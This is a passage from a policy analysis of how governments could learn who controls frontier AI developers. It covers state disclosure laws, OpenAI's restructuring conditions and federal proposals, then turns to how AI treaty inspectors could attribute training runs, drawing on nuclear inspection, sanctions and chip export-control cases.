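Companies that only host, license or deploy other people's models are not developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. SpaceX and Google have to comply for the models they train themselves, but not as suppliers to Anthropic. Lenders and companies that lease out chips have no duties unless they control a developer. A government agency that trains its own model also has none, because the New York Act defines a "person"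 as a private individual or nongovernmental organisation.

The missing definition matters most for a well-funded lab with no revenue. Suppose a cloud company supplies all of a new lab's chips and owns 40% of the lab through non-voting shares. The lab trains a model above the threshold but has no revenue. If the cloud company controls the lab, the cloud company's revenue counts towards the $500 million and the lab is a large developer. If it doesn't, the lab never has to disclose its owners, even though the cloud company could stop all the lab's work. The lab must still report critical safety incidents, which include thefts of weights that lead to death or injury, and publish a short report about any model it deploys.

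A draft federal statute by Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, does define control, with a threshold of 25% of the voting interests or the right to appoint a majority of the governing body. This would identify both the founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, which is a great improvement on the state laws. But the draft counts only votes and appointments, so it would miss both Amazon and the invented cloud company.

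By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model and developer. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a particular company. The affiliate rule makes this hard to verify, since an outsider would need the private contracts to know whether one company controls another.

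### What California, Illinois and Europe require

| | Ownership | Internal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Owners of 5% if private, 50% if listed | Describe "internal governance practices" |
| California | Nothing | The same |
| Illinois | A disclosure statement, whose form and contents a state agency prescribes | The same from 2028, with an annual outside audit |
| EU code | Only the developer's legal name | Assign named roles for overseeing, managing and checking risks |

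California's SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company stops insiders from transferring unreleased weights, and how it reviews risks when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. It does not have to identify who makes either decision.

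A developer that describes its procedures in its framework can be fined for not following them. If a New York framework says that two named officers approve every release, a release that only one of them approved is a violation. The developer can change the rule by publishing the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The risk of a fine gives companies some reason to describe their procedures vaguely, and officials will have to keep this in mind when they read the first frameworks.

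Illinois comes closest to examining actual control. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, whose report must include an assessment of the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the safety rules. An auditor who took "empowerment" seriously would check whether the officer in charge of safety has ever stopped anything, as well as whether the post exists.

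The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that the auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Under the senate's text, the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's own premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer publishes the auditor's report with redactions, and the copies it must send to the state may also be redacted. Officials could therefore learn that an auditor found a weakness without learning whose decision it concerned.

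Employees may fill some of these gaps. Someone who saw an executive overrule the safety staff would be a better source on who actually makes decisions than any framework. California protects staff of AI developers who report serious dangers, and so does Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's Act has no such protection.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most detailed on internal responsibility. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assign oversight, day-to-day risk management, monitoring and internal checks to suitable people or bodies, such as a board committee, a head of research or an internal auditor. They describe these assignments in a framework that the European Commission's AI Office can read.

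The code shows whom a company has made responsible, but that is only formal control. The code doesn't require the company to identify a supplier that could overrule those people by withdrawing its chips. Coverage is also uneven, since in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

European law is better than the American statutes at covering whoever is behind a project. The AI Act regulates "providers", including companies that have someone else develop a model and then market it under their own name. In New York, a company that commissioned a model could argue that its contractor, rather than the company itself, had "initiated" the training.

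### The conditions on OpenAI

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI began as one. Before its 2025 restructuring, the company therefore had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Delaware's Kathy Jennings said she would not object if OpenAI met certain conditions. California's Rob Bonta reached a separate agreement that includes many of the same conditions and commits the company to staying in California.

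The Delaware conditions deal directly with who decides. They secure the OpenAI Foundation's power over the company's board and its safety committee's power to halt a release, and they add several other terms:

- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The chair of the Foundation's safety committee may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get.
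- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes in its corporate governance.

The last condition is unusually valuable because it requires notice before a change, which would let Jennings object while OpenAI could still alter its plans. Under New York's rule, officials find out afterwards, when the developer renews its statement.

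The condition probably covers an attempt to weaken the Foundation's right to appoint directors. It is much less likely to cover two changes in 2026 that affected who has a say over releases. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal, changing the licence and the rules on where OpenAI sells its models. In August, OpenAI closed its Preparedness team. Lawyers might reasonably call the Microsoft deal a commercial contract and the team's closure an internal reorganisation.

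These conditions apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to set terms for the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Proposals in Washington

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, and none would override stronger state laws. They are mainly about testing and blocking models, but they would reveal different amounts about who decides:

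- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could make the applicant say who had authorised the request.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see who overrules whom. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably reveal least.

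DLA Piper describes another draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Those auditors' findings about control would depend on what the government told them to check.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes evaluators inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training, and it suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. To enforce that wait, inspectors would need to know when staff first put a model to work and who allowed it. Those records would reveal a good deal about decisions inside a company but little about the suppliers and stockholders outside it, including the founders' company through which Amodei shares control of Anthropic's general vote.

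### Four additions to the form

New York could learn much more by adding a few items to the statement it already requires. The following draft is this reference's own suggestion:

1. *Contracts.* Identify every party that supplies at least 10% of your compute, or has promised funding worth at least 10% of your annual revenue. For each, give the notice period, the conditions for payment and the grounds for ending the contract.
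2. *Consent rights.* Identify anyone outside the company who can block or delay a training run, a release, a transfer of weights or a change in the company's structure, or who must be consulted first. Include side letters.
3. *Overrides.* Identify everyone who can elect or remove directors, whatever their shares are worth. Say who can remove those rights, and what agreement they need.
4. *Key people.* Name those who approve large training runs, releases and access to weights, and anyone who directs 5% or more of the votes, including votes held by proxy.

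Developers would report changes to items 1, 2 and 4 within 30 days. They would report changes to item 3 before they took effect, as OpenAI must do in Delaware. Private and listed companies would fill in the same form, which would end with an open question about any other way an outsider could influence these decisions, like the one US defence contractors answer about foreign influence.

Each item would have shown officials something that they or the public learned late. Item 1 would cover SpaceX's right to leave Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Item 2 would have disclosed Google's consultation rights at Anthropic from the start. Item 3 would have shown who could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust while people still had only incomplete documents to argue from. Item 4 would identify a new member of the founders' company, whose successors are on a confidential list.

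New York may not need a new law to require disclosure of supply contracts. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act separately allows extra reporting that would help safety and transparency. A developer could challenge a rule about supply contracts as too far from the Act's purpose of preventing catastrophes. The state could answer that it needs to know who is able to stop a dangerous project in order to stop one.

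A federal register is unlikely to show who controls frontier AI developers. Congress created a register of companies' beneficial owners, but the Treasury has since widened the exemptions. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, recommends that the Treasury address the resulting gaps. Even the original rules exempted listed companies and most large businesses, so the register would mainly have helped identify the people behind holding companies.

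### Cost, secrecy and leaks

The burden on developers would be modest. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue would file, and their lawyers already have the contracts. Anthropic has had to review many of its contracts for its prospectus. The hardest part would be deciding which clauses amount to a right to delay a release. The first filing would take much longer than later ones.

The state may struggle more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not announce the first full-time hire at New York's AI office until September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November. Developers pay the office's running costs, so funding is less of a problem than finding people who can read a chip lease. A long form that nobody checks would also be worse than a short one,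 because developers could point to it as proof of openness. This is a good reason to limit the form to four items.

Trade secrecy is a stronger objection. A supplier that knew exactly when a developer's other contracts ended could wait until then to raise its prices. The form can avoid much of this risk by leaving out chip prices and asking for ranges, such as "25% to 50% of compute", instead of exact figures. Notice periods are harder to make less precise without making them useless. The state should keep them confidential unless the developer has already published them, as Anthropic has for its contract with SpaceX.

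A leak of item 4, the list of people who can approve access to a model's weights, could do more harm than a leak of any price, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose whom to bribe, threaten or hack. The public version should give only job titles. The names could stay at the developer's offices for officials to read in person, much as Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors take away. The form should omit account names and the places where copies of the weights are stored.

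Sharing the filings between states would save developers work but create more copies to steal. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which would be safer than email. The other states don't need the names to know whether a supplier can halt a developer's work, so New York could share the first three items and keep the fourth to itself.

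Before collecting any of this, the state would have to fix the gap in its public-records exemption. No clause in the Act clearly lets officials keep secret a list of the people with access to the weights.

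## How could treaty verifiers tell who controls a lab or a data centre?

New York can demand a list of owners from any large developer that operates in the state, but an AI treaty would bind governments instead of companies. Its inspectors would therefore have to work out which government is responsible for a particular training run. Suppose a treaty limits how many very large runs each country may carry out. A country that has reached its limit could rent chips abroad, work through a foreign subsidiary, or pay a front company to hide its involvement. Inspectors who counted only the chips in that country would not detect the violation.

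### One run, four countries

Take an invented treaty that allows each member country one run a year above 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the threshold in New York's law. Inspectors find such a run in Country B, and it involves parties from four member countries:

| Party | Country | What it does | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | A | Leases 100,000 chips to the cloud operator | Take the chips back after a default |
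| Cloud operator | B | Runs the data centre | Cut off the tenant within minutes |
| Tenant | C | Employs the researchers who train the model | Start, change or stop the run |
| State investment fund | D | Pays for the compute in advance and owns 40% of the tenant in non-voting shares | Withhold the next payment |

Country D has already used its run for the year and Country C has not, so this run breaks the treaty only if it counts as D's.

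On these facts the run should count as C's, because the tenant chooses what to train. The chip owner and the cloud operator could stop the work, but they don't direct it. The fund has influence, as any large investor would. But if the fund's staff choose the training data and the tenant must send the finished weights to a server in D, the tenant is little more than a contractor. The run should then count as D's, even though the shares and the chips still have the same owners.

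Attribution therefore depends mainly on who decided what to train and who gets the weights. Separately, inspectors need to know who could stop the run so that they know whom to call in an emergency.

General international law would make it hard to hold a state responsible for a training run that it only paid for. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for violations of the laws of war by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them. The court held that the United States would be responsible only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. A state that only funded a training run could make the same argument, so an AI treaty would need its own rule about funding.

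### Finding the machines and finding the boss

Most methods for verifying AI agreements are better at detecting a large training run than at identifying who ordered it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and groups them by the cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence, need no cooperation from the suspected country. Others, such as inspections of data centres and developers, need its permission. The rest depend on special hardware, including chips whose location can be verified.

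This kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the computer. Someone cheating can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key. For the invented run, the check would only confirm that the chips are in Country B, which nobody disputes.

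*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. The hardware can measure how much computing took place and may show whether it was training, but only the human sources are likely to reveal who asked for it.

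Much of the verification hardware does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can often take its place. Harack and colleagues are broadly hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which considers how states could check several possible agreements without revealing their secrets. Inspections may even work better than hardware for finding out who controls a lab or data centre, because inspectors can talk to the people who work there.

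Applied to the invented run, the methods would produce evidence like this:

| Evidence | What it might show |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | A large data centre in B is busy |
| Chip register and customs records | The owner in A bought 100,000 chips and sent them to B |
| Monitoring devices | The chips have done more than 10²⁷ calculations for one customer |
| Bank records | The fund in D pays the bill |
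| Personnel records | Half the tenant's researchers came from a state laboratory in D |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The researchers wait for approval from D before changing the training plan |

The first three rows are the same whether the run belongs to C or D. The bank and personnel records make D look suspicious, but a start-up may take foreign money and hire foreign staff for ordinary reasons. Only the testimony in the last row settles whose run it is, and it is also the easiest evidence to corrupt. Employees may fear prosecution at home, managers can coach them, and a whistleblower may be mistaken or have a grudge. An inspector would want the testimony to match something harder to invent, such as a payment made the day after an approval.

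### What nuclear inspectors can demand

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries don't divert civilian material to weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were visiting the sites it had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that widens what a country must declare and where inspectors may go.

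One of its clauses could be applied almost unchanged to training runs. A country must declare certain nuclear research, wherever it happens, if the state "funded, specifically authorized or controlled" the work or had someone do it on its behalf. Under a similar AI treaty, Country D would have to declare the run just because its fund paid for it. If C declared the run too, inspectors could compare the two declarations. A country could declare a run without accepting blame for it, so a treaty could define the duty to declare broadly and use a narrower test to decide whose run it was.

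The protocol also gives inspectors *complementary access*, which lets them visit places beyond the usual inspection points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building at a site they are already inspecting.

Inspectors did not have to prove who ordered unreported uranium enrichment in South Korea, because the country had a duty to report the work either way. In August 2004, a few months after the IAEA's Additional Protocol took effect there, South Korea told the agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched a tiny quantity of uranium with lasers in 2000. It had earlier turned down the agency's requests to visit the laser laboratories. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern about the failure to report the work but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council.

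The protocol gives inspectors much less help in getting access to people. Iran followed it voluntarily from late 2003 until early 2006. In September 2005 the agency's director general reported that inspectors still needed access to individuals and purchasing documents beyond what the protocol required. The same kinds of evidence would show who directs an AI laboratory, so an AI treaty should require access to them from the start.

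Nuclear inspectors also have physical evidence that AI inspectors would lack. In 2003 they found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, although Iran had altered the building before letting them take samples. A training run leaves logs and saved copies of the model, which an administrator can delete in minutes, so inspectors would need devices that record the computing as it happens.

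### Following front companies

Sanctions investigators have more experience with hidden owners. From 2009 a UN panel of experts tracked how North Korea evaded sanctions. In 2017 it reported that Glocom, which advertised military radios from an address in Kuala Lumpur, was a front for a North Korean company. The panel started with physical evidence, a shipment of radios bound for Eritrea that another country had intercepted, and from there it could follow the invoices and company records.

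In July 2014 the UN imposed sanctions on Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company. Within months, 13 of the 14 ships it controlled had new registered owners and managers. The panel could still follow the ships because each one keeps the same international identification number for life, whoever owns it. A chip register could work the same way if it identified each chip or server by a permanent number rather than by its owner's name, which is likely to change.

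Bank records can expose a funder, though often slowly. In 2016 US prosecutors charged a Chinese trading company with using front companies to move dollars for a sanctioned North Korean bank. They said the scheme had begun in 2009.

The UN panel ended in April 2024 because Russia vetoed its renewal. The inspectors of an AI treaty would need a mandate that no single member could end. Otherwise, a member might stop an investigation that was getting close to someone important.

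### A test case in Singapore

Officials who enforce US export controls already face the question that treaty inspectors would face. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so they must work out whether a buyer elsewhere is acting for a Chinese company. Some cases involve simple smuggling. In November 2025 US prosecutors alleged that a group had sent 400 Nvidia chips to China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property. The group had received nearly $4 million in transfers from China.

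Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a much harder case. It became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to a Bloomberg report that Liang (2026) cites in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. According to the register, a company called Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed's shares, and one man is the sole director of both companies. Liang went to Swiftdata's registered address and found an interior design firm that had worked there for more than four years and had never heard of either company.

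The register was also a poor guide to who ran the business. Alice Huang stopped being a Megaspeed director in November 2023, but US officials interviewed her as its chief executive in 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals worth $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). That total includes loans and overlapping transactions, so it overstates the business Megaspeed did. One entry shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for 615 computing systems.

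Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary also pledged specified equipment to Apex as security in a 2024 agreement, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Apex was therefore the customer, a source of money and a secured creditor. It combined two of the roles in the invented case and had some of the chip owner's power, so it probably had a good deal of influence over its supplier.

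None of this shows who used the chips. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) says that Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead or who the end users were, and the records don't show any hardware reaching China. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that US officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia had all inspected it and found no violations.

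Those inspections may have been accurate and still have missed what treaty verifiers would need to know. An inspector can count every chip in a Malaysian data centre without learning that a customer in another country is using them over the internet. Megaspeed has now promised a "comprehensive census" of its chips, led by a US law firm, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Baker and colleagues cite a similar practice at the IAEA, which re-establishes a nuclear site's physical inventory when its findings are unclear. This is slow and expensive. A census could show whether any of Megaspeed's chips are missing, but to show who had trained what, the company would also need to produce its customers' usage records.

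The investigation has also taken longer than a training run. US officials became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 and put it on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. In that time a tenant could have completed at least two nine-month training runs.

### Renting chips from abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent restricted chips in another country without breaking US rules. A new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to or for a company that is headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in, China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

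Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't stay below the limit by spreading a job across several sites. The limit is very low by frontier standards, since 760 H100s at typical efficiency would take more than ten years to reach New York's threshold.

The "ultimate parent" test works well on Apex, since Alibaba has its headquarters in China. It would work badly on a tenant that took instructions from someone in China but whose registered owners were all in Singapore. The words "to or for" might cover that tenant, but officials would have to prove whom it was working for. In the invented case, the fund owns only 40% of the tenant and is not its parent. A rule based on headquarters would attribute the run to C even if the fund directed every step.

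### The 50% rule

Another US rule is meant to cover subsidiaries. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. In September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so the restrictions would apply to a company in which two listed organisations each own 25%.

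The rule is not in force. The department suspended it for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to that truce. If so, whether the rule is in force depends on negotiations in which the companies it covers may have no part.

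For now, officials must name each subsidiary separately. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that on November 23 they listed Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four of its subsidiaries and Apex. Liang does not name Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, which appears in the records that Reuters reviewed. If Megaspeed owns at least half of that subsidiary, the 50% rule would have covered it automatically.

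The rule would have been less useful against the rest of the network. It extends restrictions from an owner down to the companies it owns, so listing Megaspeed would not have restricted Swiftdata, which was above it, or Apex, which was tied to it by contracts and a claim on equipment rather than shares. A listed owner can also escape the rule by selling 1% of a company to a friend and keeping 49%. An ownership rule saves inspectors a great deal of routine work, but evaders can plan around it, as they can with the Federal Reserve's thresholds.

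### Would governments let inspectors find out?

The methods so far depend on governments letting inspectors learn who gives the orders, and many won't. The chain of command at a state AI laboratory may be a military secret. A government can also steer a private developer through Party committees or unwritten requests, which leave inspectors with little to examine. Even an official's signature can mislead inspectors about who made a decision. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued the remote-access rule, but said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

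Governments can also rearrange control faster than inspectors can trace it. Megaspeed changed owners twice in 2023, and the North Korean ships changed owners within months. If a treaty required inspectors to establish the true chain of command before acting, they would usually act too late.

But inspectors can learn a good deal about control from its effects. If a country declares that a particular company controls a run, they can have that company order a stop and see what happens. No AI treaty provides for such a test, but it could work like an auditor's unannounced emergency drill, with three additions:

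1. Monitoring devices at the data centre record when the computing stops.
2. Inspectors note whose permission the engineers sought before they obeyed.
3. The run stays off for a period that only the inspectors know, while they check that nobody has resumed it elsewhere from a saved copy.

In the invented case, the order to stop the run would go to the tenant in C. If its engineers complied within ten minutes, that would show C can stop a run, which is what the treaty most needs from it. If they waited six hours for a call from the fund in D, the inspectors would have strong evidence that the fund was in charge, even without seeing an organisation chart.

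The test need not cost much, because developers save copies of a model regularly during training. If a stop wasted two hours of work on 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, it would cost $400,000. Keeping the length of the stop secret matters more than keeping it short, because a company might obey an order that it knew would last an hour but ignore a permanent one.

A determined state could still cheat. D could tell the tenant to obey every order immediately, so a prompt stop would not prove that D had no part in the run. That may not matter much for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, since the run stopped, but it matters a great deal for one that gives each country a quota. Inspectors enforcing a quota would still need the bank records and interviews. They would also have to find any undeclared run through the chip register, power use or a whistleblower before they could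 test it.

Verifiers should also send a stop order to the cloud operator. If the tenant refused to halt the run, the operator in B would have to choose between obeying its own government and serving a customer that had paid in advance. If B could reliably make the operator cut the tenant off, the treaty could stop that run at that site before anyone had worked out whether the run belonged to C or D.
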